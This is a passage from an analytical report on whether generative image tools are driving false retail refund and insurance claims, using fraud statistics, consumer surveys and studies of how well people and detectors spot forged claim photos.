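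The answers matter more for what they suggest about people's scruples, which limit how many of them cheaper forgery can tempt. If even half of the 45% meant what they said, a large number of ordinary customers would consider lying for a refund. But many of them could do it without an image generator, by sending back an empty box. That costs little more than the box, though unlike a forged photograph it leaves the retailer with physical evidence of the lie. If cheap forgery does bring in new people, they are likely to be those who would lie in a message but would not post an empty box.

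### How much of it is organised

In NRF's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), Happy Returns' chief executive, David Sobie, said that nearly one in five fraudulent orders came from organised networks, citing the company's internal data for 2026 so far. He said these networks recruit on social media and share repeatable methods, and argued that the fraud that does retailers real harm isn't the work of a few opportunistic shoppers.

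By the same figure, more than four in five fraudulent orders came from people outside any network that the company could identify. The networks could still account for most of the losses if they chose more expensive goods, but Happy Returns did not give the value of the orders. The company scores returns on signals such as timing, location and frequency, which make it easier to link a group's claims than to catch someone who cheats once. The true share of organised fraud could therefore be lower than one in five, unless the more skilful networks look like unconnected customers.

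Happy Returns has published only one figure, which does not show whether the organised share of fraud is changing. As total fraud rises, that share should fall if generative tools mainly help ordinary customers and rise if they mainly help bulk filers. The figure also comes from a business built around customers handing over goods in person, so it is a poor guide to claims in which the customer keeps the goods.

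### No breakdown by claim size

The largest recent survey of online merchants is Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, produced with the Merchant Risk Council, an association of fraud and payment specialists. It covers 1,278 merchants in 37 countries, who answered in November and December 2025. Refund and policy abuse was the most common type of fraud, affecting 41% of merchants in the past year. Sixty-one percent said it had increased, including a fifth who reported a rise of at least 20%.

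The two percentages are hard to reconcile, since a merchant that has not experienced refund abuse can't have seen more of it. The second question may have been answered only by merchants that had reported refund abuse, in which case about a quarter of all merchants saw a rise. Or perhaps more people recognise the problem when a question describes it in detail, since a later question listed specific forms of abuse and only 3% said they had experienced none of them.

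However, the share of merchants reporting each of 14 types of fraud fell for the second year in a row, and the average number of types per merchant dropped from 4.2 to 3.8. Some of the decline may come from a change in the sample, which included more merchants in Europe, where refund abuse is less common, and fewer in North America. Only 28% of the 69 participating Merchant Risk Council members, which tend to be larger and have better fraud controls, reported a rise in refund abuse.

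The most common form of refund abuse was the false claim that goods never arrived, which 52% of merchants had seen. This claim needs no picture, so it took almost no effort to fake even before generative tools appeared, though merchants can often check it against a delivery record. Image generators add less when customers can simply report a missing parcel than they would if a damage claim were the only way to get a free product. They become more useful when couriers photograph deliveries or the buyer has already claimed several missing parcels.

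Visa's survey comes closest to measuring AI forgery in a question about first-party misuse, which broadly means fraud by the genuine customer. Among merchants that had seen such misuse increase, 30% blamed newer tools and tactics. That answer covered both fraud sold as a service and consumers who use AI to misrepresent delivered items, so some of the 30% may never have seen a forged picture. More merchants blamed customers who had learned to "game the system" (39%) or growth in their own orders (35%).

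NRF, Appriss Retail and Visa do not report false claims by value or separate refunds granted on a photograph alone from other refunds. Visa's published list of questions covers neither subject.

Merchants also have the least reason to record small false claims. Merchants in Visa's survey put the average cost of resolving a dispute over first-party misuse at $82. If that excludes the refund, a merchant who fights a false $40 claim and wins is still $42 worse off than if they had paid it. Most would pay, and they are unlikely to record an uncontested refund as fraud.

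ReBound Returns, which manages returns for retailers, analysed a British dataset of one million returned orders from July 2025 to May 2026 and found £29 million of potentially fraudulent returns, according to Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026). Business Reporter's *returns fraud is hiding in plain sight* adds that ReBound flagged nearly 39,000 of the returns as suspicious. If the two figures describe the same returns, the average is about £740, far more than a small claim.

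That average is surprisingly high, perhaps because the flagged returns were mostly luxury goods or large orders, or because ReBound counted the value of the whole order when only one item came back. The system may also flag returns because they are expensive. The data consist of returned orders, so they would probably leave out a shopper who sent a picture of a torn £15 shirt and kept it. ReBound's figures are evidence that suspicious returns can be expensive, but not that small forged claims are rare.

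### Data that would settle it

Marketplaces and large retailers already hold most of the records needed for a proper test. A useful dataset would list every refund claim, including those where the customer returned nothing.

| Detail | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Amount refunded and price of the item | Counting small and large claims separately |
| Reason for the claim and evidence the payer asked for | Identifying claims settled on a photograph alone |
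| Whether the goods came back, and who bore the cost | Including refunds that return figures may miss |
| Date, starting well before September 2023 | Comparing claims before and after generative editing became widely available |
| Age of the account and links to other accounts | Telling ordinary customers from bulk filers |
| Result of a check on randomly chosen claims | Estimating the false share without relying on suspicion |

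The first five would allow a comparison even if nobody knew which claims were false. Suppose damage claims for mugs refunded on a photograph rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000 orders, while claims for similar mugs that customers must send back rise from 10 to 11. The second rise shows the general increase in breakage or complaining. Subtracting it from the first leaves five claims per 1,000 orders as an estimate of the extra false ones. The two kinds of mug would have to be equally fragile and travel with the same couriers, and the shop could not have changed its rules for either during the period.

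Amazon may be best placed to do this, because its sellers set their own price limits for refunds without return. A buyer can therefore be allowed to keep one seller's product after a refund but have to return a nearly identical one from another seller. Any difference in claims may be slow to appear, though, while buyers don't know which products they can keep.

The random checks would measure the share of claims that are false directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a payer would need to check about 1,140 claims in each period. At $15 a check, two periods would cost about $34,000, which is trivial for a large marketplace but far too much for a shop that earns a few cents on each box of fruit. Checks that start now can't show what the share was before image generators, but they would show whether it is still rising and whether it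 is higher for small claims than for large ones.

The payer could run a simple check by paying a courier to collect the supposedly broken item. Some honest customers will already have thrown it away, so the payer should still pay claims as usual when the item is missing and track whether the share of missing items grows over time, particularly among claims that came with a photograph.

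## What insurance fraud figures show

Each year the Association of British Insurers, a trade body, reports how many false claims insurers detected and what those claims were worth, two figures that retailers lack. The average value should fall if many new small claims are coming in, and rise if fraudsters are inflating large ones. The association counts dishonest applications for cover separately.

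### Number and value since 2022

The 2024 figures are consistent with a shift toward more numerous, smaller claims. The ABI reported 98,400 false claims, up 12% from 88,100 in 2023, but their total value rose by only 2%, to £1.16 billion. The average claim fell from about £12,900 to £11,800. The consumer group Which?, in *6 legal ways to cut the cost of your insurance*, suggested that false claims might be getting smaller.

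The following year, the number of bogus claims detected fell by 2.7% to 93,900, while their value rose by 14% to £1.34 billion, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, which covers the association's October 2026 announcement. The average claim rose to £14,300. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, and the association's head of fraud both concluded that fraudsters were aiming for larger sums.

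| Year | Detected false claims | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 72,000 | About £1.06 billion | £14,600 |
| 2023 | 88,100 | £1.14 billion | £12,900 |
| 2024, first published | 98,400 | £1.16 billion | £11,800 |
| 2024, revised | About 96,500 | £1.18 billion | £12,200 |
| 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |

The association appears to have revised its 2024 figures. It compared the 2025 value with a 2024 value of £1.18 billion instead of £1.16 billion. It also reported a 2.7% fall in the count to 93,900, which implies about 96,500 in 2024, a figure the Australian trade site Insurance News had already published. On the revised figures, the average still fell in 2024, but by 5–6% instead of 9%.

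Outlets also give different numbers of claims for 2023. Insurance Times' *With insurers continuing to detect over £1bn worth bogus claims* (2025) gives 81,100, and Recamara (2026), in *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*, gives 84,400. Only 88,100 fits the 12% rise to 98,400 in 2024. The other two would make the rise 21% or 17%. The 81,100 looks like a misprint. The 84,400 is probably the association's first count for 2023, because Recamara pairs it with an earlier estimate of the total value, £1.1 billion. The average claim value fell in 2024 whichever count is right.

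The row for 2022 is an estimate based on the association's average for that year, which is still the record, and Recamara's report that the value of detected fraud rose by 4% to £1.1 billion in 2023. Because £1.1 billion is rounded, the number of claims in 2022 could have been anywhere from about 69,000 to 76,000.

The number of detected false claims rose by roughly 30% from 2022, before Adobe added its generative tool to Photoshop, to 2025, well after. Their total value rose by roughly 26%, so the average false claim hardly changed in size and, after inflation, shrank somewhat. The fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 largely cancelled out, so neither year is a good guide on its own.

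### Where the larger claims came from

The association gives separate 2025 figures for motor, property and travel insurance, and the figure for the rest is the total minus those three. The 2024 averages in this table are approximate because they combine first-published figures with revised ones.

| Type of insurance | Claims, 2025 | Value, 2025 | Average, 2025 | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
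| Motor | 51,900 | £625 million | £12,000 | £11,100 |
| Property | 17,700 | £201 million | £11,400 | £10,300 |
| Travel | 4,500 | £8.6 million | £1,900 | £3,000 |
| All other types | 19,800 | £505 million | £25,500 | About £17,000 |

About £100 million of the £160 million increase came from the last row. That row is probably mostly liability insurance, which pays people a policyholder has injured, such as a shopper who slips on a wet floor. If the average in that row had stayed at £17,000, the average for all false claims would have been about £12,500 in 2025, only slightly above the revised figure for 2024.

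Injury claims depend on medical evidence, lost earnings and witnesses, so an easily faked picture of damage does little to support a false one, although a forged payslip or medical report might. These claims can also be very large. Allianz UK (2026) describes a cyclist who claimed £10 million after a fairly modest collision, citing a need for round-the-clock care. Surveillance then showed the cyclist regularly leaving home with no apparent symptoms. That claim was worth more than the combined value of the 4,500 false travel claims that British insurers detected in 2025.

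The average false motor claim rose by about 8%. Repairs have become more expensive, so a false claim for the same damage is now larger. The association reported fewer but more costly motor cases, although 51,900 is slightly more than the 51,700 it first published for 2024, a number it has presumably revised upwards as well. Property claims became fewer, and their average value reached a record.

Travel insurance shows the small-claims pattern clearly. Detected cases rose by 85% from 2024 to 2025, but their value rose by only 16%. These percentages imply that insurers caught about 2,400 false travel claims in 2024, averaging £3,000 each. The 2,100 or so additional claims in 2025 added about £1.2 million, or roughly £570 each if the average for the others stayed the same.

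Travel insurance is also an easy target for forgery with cheap generative tools, because the loss usually happens abroad, where an insurer can't easily inspect anything, and the evidence is mostly receipts, medical notes and photographs. But travel makes up 5% of detected false claims and less than 1% of their value. The association gave no reason for the increase in cases, and with so few to begin with, one large insurer could have found 2,000 more by using new screening software, without any change in customers' behaviour.

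### What individual insurers found

Aviva declined more than 12,700 suspect claims worth £127 million in 2024 (Aviva, 2025) and reported more than 18,400 worth £233 million for 2025. The 2025 total is 45% higher in number and 83% higher in value, but the two totals aren't directly comparable because the later one includes, for the first time, the brands of Direct Line, a competitor Aviva bought in July 2025.

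Aviva's figures without Direct Line are more useful. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, which Aviva attributed to more high-value attempts to inflate claims. It said fraudsters were moving from staged collisions to exaggerating vehicle damage, repair bills, injuries and credit hire (the cost of a replacement car while the claimant's own is off the road). The value of detected liability fraud rose by 32% while the number of cases stayed about the same, so the average false liability claim must have grown by about a third. Home insurance fraud rose by 15%, often through exaggerated damage or contents in an otherwise genuine claim.

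This is what the model predicts for people who already have a real loss to inflate. Aviva also saw more AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor claims, but did not say how much of the 39% they explain. Much of the inflation it describes doesn't require them. A repairer who overcharges or a loss assessor (someone a policyholder hires to handle a claim) who pads the schedule of works needs only to write a higher figure.

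Other insurers do not report the shift away from staged crashes that Aviva does. At Allianz UK, staged accidents rose by 84% in 2025, and accidents in which a fraudster drives into an innocent motorist rose by 61%. Across the industry, detected cases of contrived incidents and losses rose by 30% to about 5,600, according to Actuarial Post. Exaggerated losses remain far more common, with 26,900 cases. Fraudsters may be using different methods with different insurers, or each insurer may be finding the kinds of fraud its investigators look for.

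Allianz UK's half-yearly totals for detected fraud vary widely. The total for the first half of 2025 was £92.6 million, up 34% on a year earlier (Allianz UK, 2025). The full-year total rose 10.5%, from £157.24 million in 2024 (Allianz UK, 2025) to £173.9 million, so the second-half total must have been about 8% lower than a year earlier. The totals also include policy fraud, such as ghost brokers selling fake or invalid insurance, so dividing them by the 34,200 cases doesn't give the average size of a false claim.

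Admiral had the steepest increase. It detected £86.8 million of false motor, home and travel claims in 2025, 71% more than in 2024, according to Admiral's *The White Lie Effect*. Admiral attributed the rise to more exaggeration by customers and better detection, but did not separate their effects or give the number of claims. The extra £36 million equals more than a fifth of the industry-wide increase. If much of it came from better detection, and other insurers also improved their methods, better detection may explain a good part of the 14% national rise.

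Zurich UK reports the number and value of the fraudulent claims it detects by type of insurance, and these figures moved in different directions for different types. The table compares an earlier 12-month period, from Zurich UK's *£260,000 worth of fake claims detected every day in last year*, with the year to September 2026, from Simms's *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (2026). Casualty claims are mainly for injuries.

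| Type of claim | Earlier year | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty | 1,996 claims, average £30,600 | 2,380 claims, average £25,900 |
| Motor | 990 claims, average £14,400 | 1,027 claims, average £27,400 |
| Property | 1,063 claims, average £18,200 | 951 claims, average £20,600 |

False casualty claims became more frequent and smaller, while the average false motor claim nearly doubled in value. Even Zurich's lowest category average is five figures, so these claims are not small in the way refunds are. The property comparison is uncertain because Zurich UK gave an average of £21,381 for the earlier year, which does not match the total value and number of claims it reported. Using that average, false property claims became slightly smaller.

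### Doctored pictures and altered receipts

Insurers noticed doctored evidence before generative tools became common. Allianz recorded a 300% rise between 2021–22 and 2022–23 in cases where people used apps to distort real images, videos or documents, according to The Independent. Allianz called these edited files "shallow fakes", as opposed to deepfakes, which software makes from scratch. Without a count, a 300% rise could mean 10 cases becoming 40 or 1,000 becoming 4,000. Most of the rise came before September 2023, so ordinary editing apps were responsible for it. In the press release that gave the 300% figure, Allianz also reported a 29% rise in all the fraud its personal insurance business prevented in 2023.

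The cases that insurers choose to publicise range from trivial to very large. The Independent describes a student who claimed from Zurich for frozen food spoiled in a power cut, using a digitally altered receipt on which the student had forgotten to raise the number of reward points. Another customer claimed for lost baggage with a receipt that Zurich already had from an earlier baggage claim, but with the date altered. Admiral found claims for damaged luggage that used pictures from the internet, and one for a designer watch that an AI filter had made to look broken.

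At the larger end of the scale, Allianz UK received an £80,000 claim for a flooded kitchen that investigators found had never flooded (Allianz UK, 2026). The repair invoices were fake, and in the photographs the ripples looked wrong and the reflections did not match the cupboards. Allianz UK says it sees AI-altered evidence across all its personal and business products.

In another of its cases, fraudsters used a picture of a van that a tradesman had posted on his business's social media page. They added a cracked bumper to the picture, attached a false repair invoice for about £1,000, and pursued a claim in his name for an accident that never happened. They did not need a damaged vehicle or a van of their own. If impersonation like this works often enough, the number of policies a fraudster can buy no longer limits the number of claims they can file.

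According to Zurich UK's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud*, some fraudsters also invent the repair invoices, the engineer's report and the estimate, so the whole accident exists only on paper. This takes hours less work per claim than staging a crash and avoids some physical danger. That saving is much larger than the price of a picture, and it applies to claims worth thousands of pounds.

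The association's older cases also include people who filed many small claims. The ABI describes a man who received 20 months in prison for eight counts of fraud involving fake home insurance claims under several identities. He collected nearly £12,000, or about £1,500 per count, and had committed similar offences before. Which?'s *Insurance fraud tops 1bn* describes a serial fraudster from 2023 whose false claims for broken televisions, laptops and phones totalled £11,750. Neither account mentions generative tools. Evidently, one person can profit from small false claims without them, at least until insurers share information.

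### What policyholders say they would do

The number of small false claims depends partly on how many ordinary customers would consider making one. Verisk (2026) commissioned a survey of 1,000 American adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Of these adults, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to a claim photo or document to strengthen a claim, even if it broke the insurer's rules.

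The share varied greatly by age:

| Generation | At least somewhat likely to make a small edit |
|---|---|
| Gen Z | 55% |
| Millennials | 49% |
| Gen X | 28% |
| Baby boomers | 12% |

The 36% is a poor estimate of how many people would lie, because a "small, rule-bending edit" can be fairly innocent. When Verisk asked which edits were acceptable, 52% of consumers chose adjusting the brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 39% chose cropping out the background. Far fewer accepted exaggerating the damage (15%), creating a photo of damage that never occurred (13%), or changing the amount on an invoice or receipt (11%).

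Even 13% is a lot of people, though it probably overstates intent, since approving of something in a survey is easier than doing it to one's own insurer. Most respondents (63%) called altering a photo or document a serious issue regardless of the amount of money. In a separate British survey, 13% told Admiral they had inflated an insurance claim, and 25% had felt tempted to. Those answers cover past behaviour by any method, so they include people who added a camera to a claim years before image generators were available.

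Of the consumers Verisk surveyed, 57% had used AI editing tools, and 44% of those users called the result very realistic. 41% of consumers knew someone who had used such tools to alter or create a photo, video or document for financial gain, in insurance claims, product returns or online sales. The share of people who have done this themselves could be much smaller. If 1% of the population had done it, and each person knew 50 others well enough to hear about it, about 39% would know at least one offender.

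In Verisk's survey, 60% of respondents expected someone whose fraud was discovered to face legal action or criminal charges, but only 21% thought insurers were very likely to detect edits to a real photo. That doubt weakens the deterrent effect of a heavy penalty. In Admiral's survey, 19% said fear of legal consequences would discourage them most from exaggerating a claim, and 27% did not realise what counts as insurance fraud. The threat of a penalty does not deter people who think exaggeration is legal.

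The age gap in Verisk's answers may exist because younger people know the tools better, have fewer scruples or are more willing to admit to dishonesty. If younger customers do forge more, they will probably do it on the claims they have, which are mostly small ones for phones, luggage and cheap cars. The survey can't test this because Verisk didn't ask how the size of a claim would affect people's answers.

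### Why detected fraud can mislead

Small claims are rarely worth checking, so a rise in small false claims could barely change these figures. If insurers catch 2% of false claims under £500, an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 such claims a year would add 200 detected claims. That would raise the association's count by 0.2%, which is small beside the several per cent by which the count changes each year for other reasons.

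The average detected motor fraud is much larger than the average motor claim. The Independent reported in May 2024 that the average claim paid had reached a record £4,800, while the false motor claims that insurers detected that year averaged £11,100. Fraudsters may seek large payouts, and false injury claims cost more than claims for dents. But the gap would also appear if insurers mostly looked for fraud among expensive claims.

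The number of fraudulent claims that insurers detect can change a lot over time. Insurance Age's *Number of fraudulent household insurance claims eclipsing motor, warns ABI*, published well before image generators, reports 335 detected fraudulent claims a day worth £2.3 million, an average of about £6,900. Home claims accounted for 170 of them, typically for carpets and furniture that householders had deliberately stained, blaming a spilled drink. In 2025 insurers detected about 48 false property claims a day. Householders may be making fewer false claims, but it seems at least as likely that insurers now decline, settle or overlook them without classing them as fraud.

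Investigations also take time, so a year's total of detected fraud does not match the false claims made that year. When Aviva reported the 12,700 claims it had declined in 2024, it was still investigating another 14,600. Some of those will have entered the 2025 total. Liability claims in particular can run for years, and a court may expose a lie in 2025 that was told long before. If an insurer cleared a backlog of old cases, fraud would seem to have surged.

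The recorded value of a fraudulent claim may exceed the amount falsely claimed. Aviva says it rejects the entire claim when it finds fraud in an otherwise legitimate home claim. Suppose a burgled householder with £9,000 of real losses falsely adds a £300 camera. If the insurer records the whole claim as fraudulent, the fraud counts as £9,300. The average value of recorded fraud could then rise because customers tell small lies within large, genuine claims. In the figures, this easy, opportunistic fraud would look like a move towards bigger payouts.

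Two thirds of the insurance professionals Verisk surveyed said that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often. The police officer who heads Britain's insurance fraud unit called the detected cases "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Actuarial Post. Neither the survey nor his remark measures how much fraud goes undetected or whether that amount has grown.

These weaknesses matter more for small claims than for large ones. Because insurers look hardest at large claims, their figures are reasonably good evidence that large false claims have not gone away. The value of detected fraud rose in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it rose most among the most expensive types of claim. This counts against the prediction that fraudsters would abandon large claims for small ones. The figures are much weaker evidence against the prediction that small false claims are multiplying alongside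 large ones, and travel insurance, the only type with an average in the low thousands, fits that prediction.

A small amount of undetected fraud could change the average substantially. If insurers missed 50,000 false claims of £300 in 2025, they lost £15 million, about 1% of the value of the fraud they detected. Adding those claims to the association's total would raise the number of false claims by 53% and cut the average from £14,300 to about £9,400. Insurers would barely notice the loss, and only random checks on small claims could show whether those false claims exist.

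## How well forged evidence can be detected, and how often honest claims are flagged

Random checks can reveal how many small claims are false only if the checks can tell a false claim from an honest one. A check's catch rate is the share of forgeries it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. Payers can usually improve one rate by letting the other get worse. For example, flagging every claim would catch every forgery but also wrongly flag every honest claim.

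### People looking at pictures

An employee who looks at a photo judges whether the damage is plausible. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues about a claim that a plastic phone case had snapped neatly across the middle. Another rejected a claim about a detached zip because the garment's construction held the zip firmly in place. A platform worker brings in two colleagues when a claim is for a large sum.

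*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) is the study closest to refund and insurance claims. The researchers collected 200 genuine photos of the kind people submit in disputes, such as dented cars, torn clothes and receipts, and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every photo. 136 volunteers without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures. They caught 65% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly rejected 36% of the real ones.

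| Type of picture | Real pictures wrongly rejected | Synthetic pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| Food spoilage | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Clothing defects | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| Product defects | 27.5% | 35.1% |

Volunteers rejected half of the real receipts because they mistook creases, warped paper and uneven printing, all common on real receipts, for signs of forgery.

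Volunteers caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. In the earlier example of a $150 claim with a $100 penalty, a check must catch about 60% of forgeries to make forging unprofitable. Someone using the Google generator could therefore expect to profit even if an untrained employee looked at every picture.

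Slower judgements were less accurate, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures. The fastest fifth of judgements took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. At $30 an hour, a 12-second judgement costs about 10 cents and a two-minute one about $1.

The volunteers knew that some pictures were fake, and they could not zoom in. Experienced claims staff who know the product might do better. Accuracy also varies with which pictures researchers choose. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on pictures chosen to be difficult.

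Experienced loan reviewers rarely noticed forged documents in a small test by Ren, Shen and colleagues (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, 2026). The researchers made 134 forged files by changing the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. Three reviewers then assessed the files without knowing that anything was wrong. They raised a concern that came from the forgery in only 14 of 132 judgements (about 11%).

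All 14 concerns the reviewers raised were about numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. No reviewer spotted a forgery by its appearance or caught any of the 31 files whose numbers were consistent. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for 42 to 47 files, or roughly 50 to 70 cents per document. The test had only three reviewers, and it gives no false-positive rate because it included no genuine files. The researchers published it under the name of Scam.ai, a company with an interest in fraud detection. Still, the results suggest that payers should compare the figures in a document before examining its appearance.

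### Image classifiers

An image classifier is software that has learned from examples to tell real pictures from generated ones. It gives each picture a score and flags those above a cutoff that the user sets. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can also judge a picture if asked. Both cost little per picture compared with staff time.

Tan and colleagues ran both kinds on their 1,400 pictures. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors and general-purpose models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, mostly alongside news stories, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

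| Test | Forgeries caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, four general-purpose models | 32% to 58% | None |
| Tan and colleagues, three specialised detectors | 0% to 9% | At most 2.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, ten visual detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues, eight general-purpose models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Yu and colleagues, best model (Gemini-3.8-Flash) | 60% | 1.6% |

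General-purpose models did better than software built for the job in both tests. Part of their success with news pictures came from background information about the events, which doesn't exist for a picture of a stranger's mug. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign burning partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire.

Running several models on the same picture is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' test, 39% of the synthetic pictures got past all four models, compared with about 10% expected from independent models with the same average catch rate. People made different mistakes from the models and often drew on everyday experience. One volunteer rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together, but all four models accepted it.

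Refund forgers often edit a real photograph, so most of the picture is genuine. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on real photos in which AI tools had filled in an area, or removed or replaced an object. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of forgeries caught and the share of real pictures accepted, ranged from 50% to 71%. Guessing scores 50%. Retraining the detectors on pictures from a newer generator raised the best score on wholly generated images to 96%, but scores on edited photos stayed between 52% and 63%.

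The editing tool mattered as much as the detector. The detector ForgeLens scored 93% on photos edited with OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and 53% on those edited with Google's Nano Banana 2. A payer does not know which tool a claimant used, so a high score on one tool gives little reassurance. In an earlier test, *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025) found that Hive's widely used detector caught 55 of 100 partly edited images.

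Yu and colleagues describe a photo that somebody submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. Two parked vehicles had been edited out of it. That is close to a false claim, but none of these studies tested real photos of goods or cars with damage added by AI. Tan and colleagues tested wholly generated images of damaged goods, and the edits in Jiang and colleagues' test changed objects without breaking them. The detection rate for the most obvious kind of refund forgery is therefore unknown.

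### Compressed pictures and ordinary phone photos

Websites and messaging apps shrink photographs before anyone examines them, which can remove the faint traces that classifiers look for. JPEG, the usual photo format, has a quality setting of up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), four existing detectors had balanced accuracies of 73% to 91% at quality 100 and 65% to 75% at quality 30. The paper's new detector fell only from 93% to 90%. In Jiang and colleagues' test, one detector dropped from 84% at quality 90 to 57% at quality 50, while the best fell from 96% to 89%.

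Both tests used entirely generated pictures. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that resizing a picture and saving it again lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points, and warns that a false accusation can harm a real person.

Commercial detectors seem to cope better with moderate compression. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Sightengine caught 68% of AI images at quality 80 and Hive caught 78%. More than 98% of the images they flagged were AI images. If half the test images were real, Hive wrongly flagged about 1% of the real ones.

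False positives can be far more common on ordinary phone photos. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran 12 detectors on 9,115 real smartphone pictures, though one slow detector was run on only 738. They set each detector's cut-off at the score where it wrongly flagged real pictures and missed generated ones at the same rate on a test set. The UnivFD detector flagged 0.2% of the phone photos when the test set used older generated images, and 39.1% when it used modern ones. With the modern test set, false-positive rates across the 12 detectors ranged from 17% to 91%.

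Most of the phones in the study were made before 2021, so it is weak evidence about current phones, which process pictures more heavily. A payer that buys a detector should therefore set the cut-off using its own customers' photos, for example from claims where it got the item back and confirmed the damage, because the seller's advertised false-positive rate may not apply to its customers.

### What the file can show

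Phones store metadata in each photo file, including the device, the time and sometimes the location. Software can instantly check whether this metadata fits the claim, at almost no cost. For instance, a photo taken a week before a parcel arrived cannot show damage from that delivery. But platforms often strip out metadata when they compress pictures, so missing metadata is not a sign of fraud.

Metadata that looks right is weak evidence too. Von Stryk and Keuper gathered just over a million web images whose metadata named a phone maker. Their filters removed almost a tenth of them as probably not photographs, including illustrations, logos and screenshots. A payer can ask about a specific contradiction in the metadata, but the absence of one does not show that a claim is honest.

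Reverse image search checks whether a picture existed before the claim. It takes seconds and works well against copied pictures, but a newly generated picture matches nothing. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said a dedicated search database was still under construction and covered little. Honest customers can also trigger a match, for instance by sending the same photo to the courier and the shop or posting it online to complain, so staff need to check who used the picture first and when.

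Signed records of origin are meant to document a picture's source when it is made. C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach to the file a record of the device or program that made the picture and any logged edits. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the file since. Google's SynthID instead hides a mark in the pixels of generated pictures.

Checking a signature or mark costs almost nothing per claim, but Tan and colleagues point out that some commercial generators don't take part in these schemes, and programs that people run on their own computers may add no mark. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the shop's detection tool mainly looks for watermarks, so it finds nothing in a picture without one. A payer could insist on photos from a camera app that signs them, but this would exclude honest customers whose phones don't support the app.

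Even a perfect signed record shows only how a picture was made. If a buyer breaks a mug on purpose and photographs it for a claim, the signature will be valid even though the claim is false.

### Asking for video or the item itself

A live video call tests whether the claimant has a damaged item and whether the damage looks consistent from every angle. Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought this was hard to fake, because generated damage often changes between angles. A ten-minute call costs about $5 in staff time at $30 an hour, so it makes little sense for an $8 phone case. A recorded clip takes staff less time to check but is weaker evidence, as the faked crab video in the Suzhou case shows.

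The main difficulty with asking claimants for real-time video is that people refuse. One merchant said that most customers declined to film themselves opening a parcel in real time. An honest buyer may have already opened the parcel or thrown the item away, or may resent the request. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence against the claimant unless the payer knows how often honest customers refuse.

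A physical return lets an inspector examine the item itself, so the picture no longer matters. It is the most reliable check and usually the most expensive, at $15 in the earlier examples. It doesn't work for food that spoils on the way back, and an inspector may be unable to tell whether a crack happened in transit or at the buyer's home. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the money is very hard to recover if the platform has already refunded the buyer.

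Markers on the goods can make both checks more useful. Some sellers attach anti-counterfeiting codes that they can scan to confirm that a returned item is the one they sent. Zhang and colleagues suggest packing goods with unique, tamper-evident patterns that a buyer would have to include in the photograph. These markers identify the item but cannot show who broke it.

### Judging the customer

Payers can check account history to see whether a customer claims unusually often, has changed addresses or shares details with other accounts, though this can't show whether a picture is forged. They already hold the records, so each check costs almost nothing. Some Chinese platforms immediately approve the first few refund requests from customers with normal accounts and look more closely at flagged accounts.

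A shop on a marketplace can see only a customer's orders with that shop, while the platform can see all of them. A new account has no record to judge, whether its owner is honest or not. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which trust scores were up to 84.6% accurate in general but did much worse against organised fraud. Interviewees also complained that some profiles reflected a customer's membership tier more than their risk.

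Account history can mislead in individual cases. For example, a buyer who orders glassware every month will report more breakages than someone who buys socks. Platform workers worried about giving account history more weight than the evidence in the case at hand.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose a payer receives 10,000 claims and runs a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. For simplicity, every false claim includes a forged picture. The two columns below use 2% and 9%, the two American estimates of return fraud, as the share of claims that are false.

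| | 2% of claims false | 9% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 900 |
| Forgeries caught | 180 | 810 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 455 |
| All claims flagged | 670 | 1,265 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 73% | 36% |

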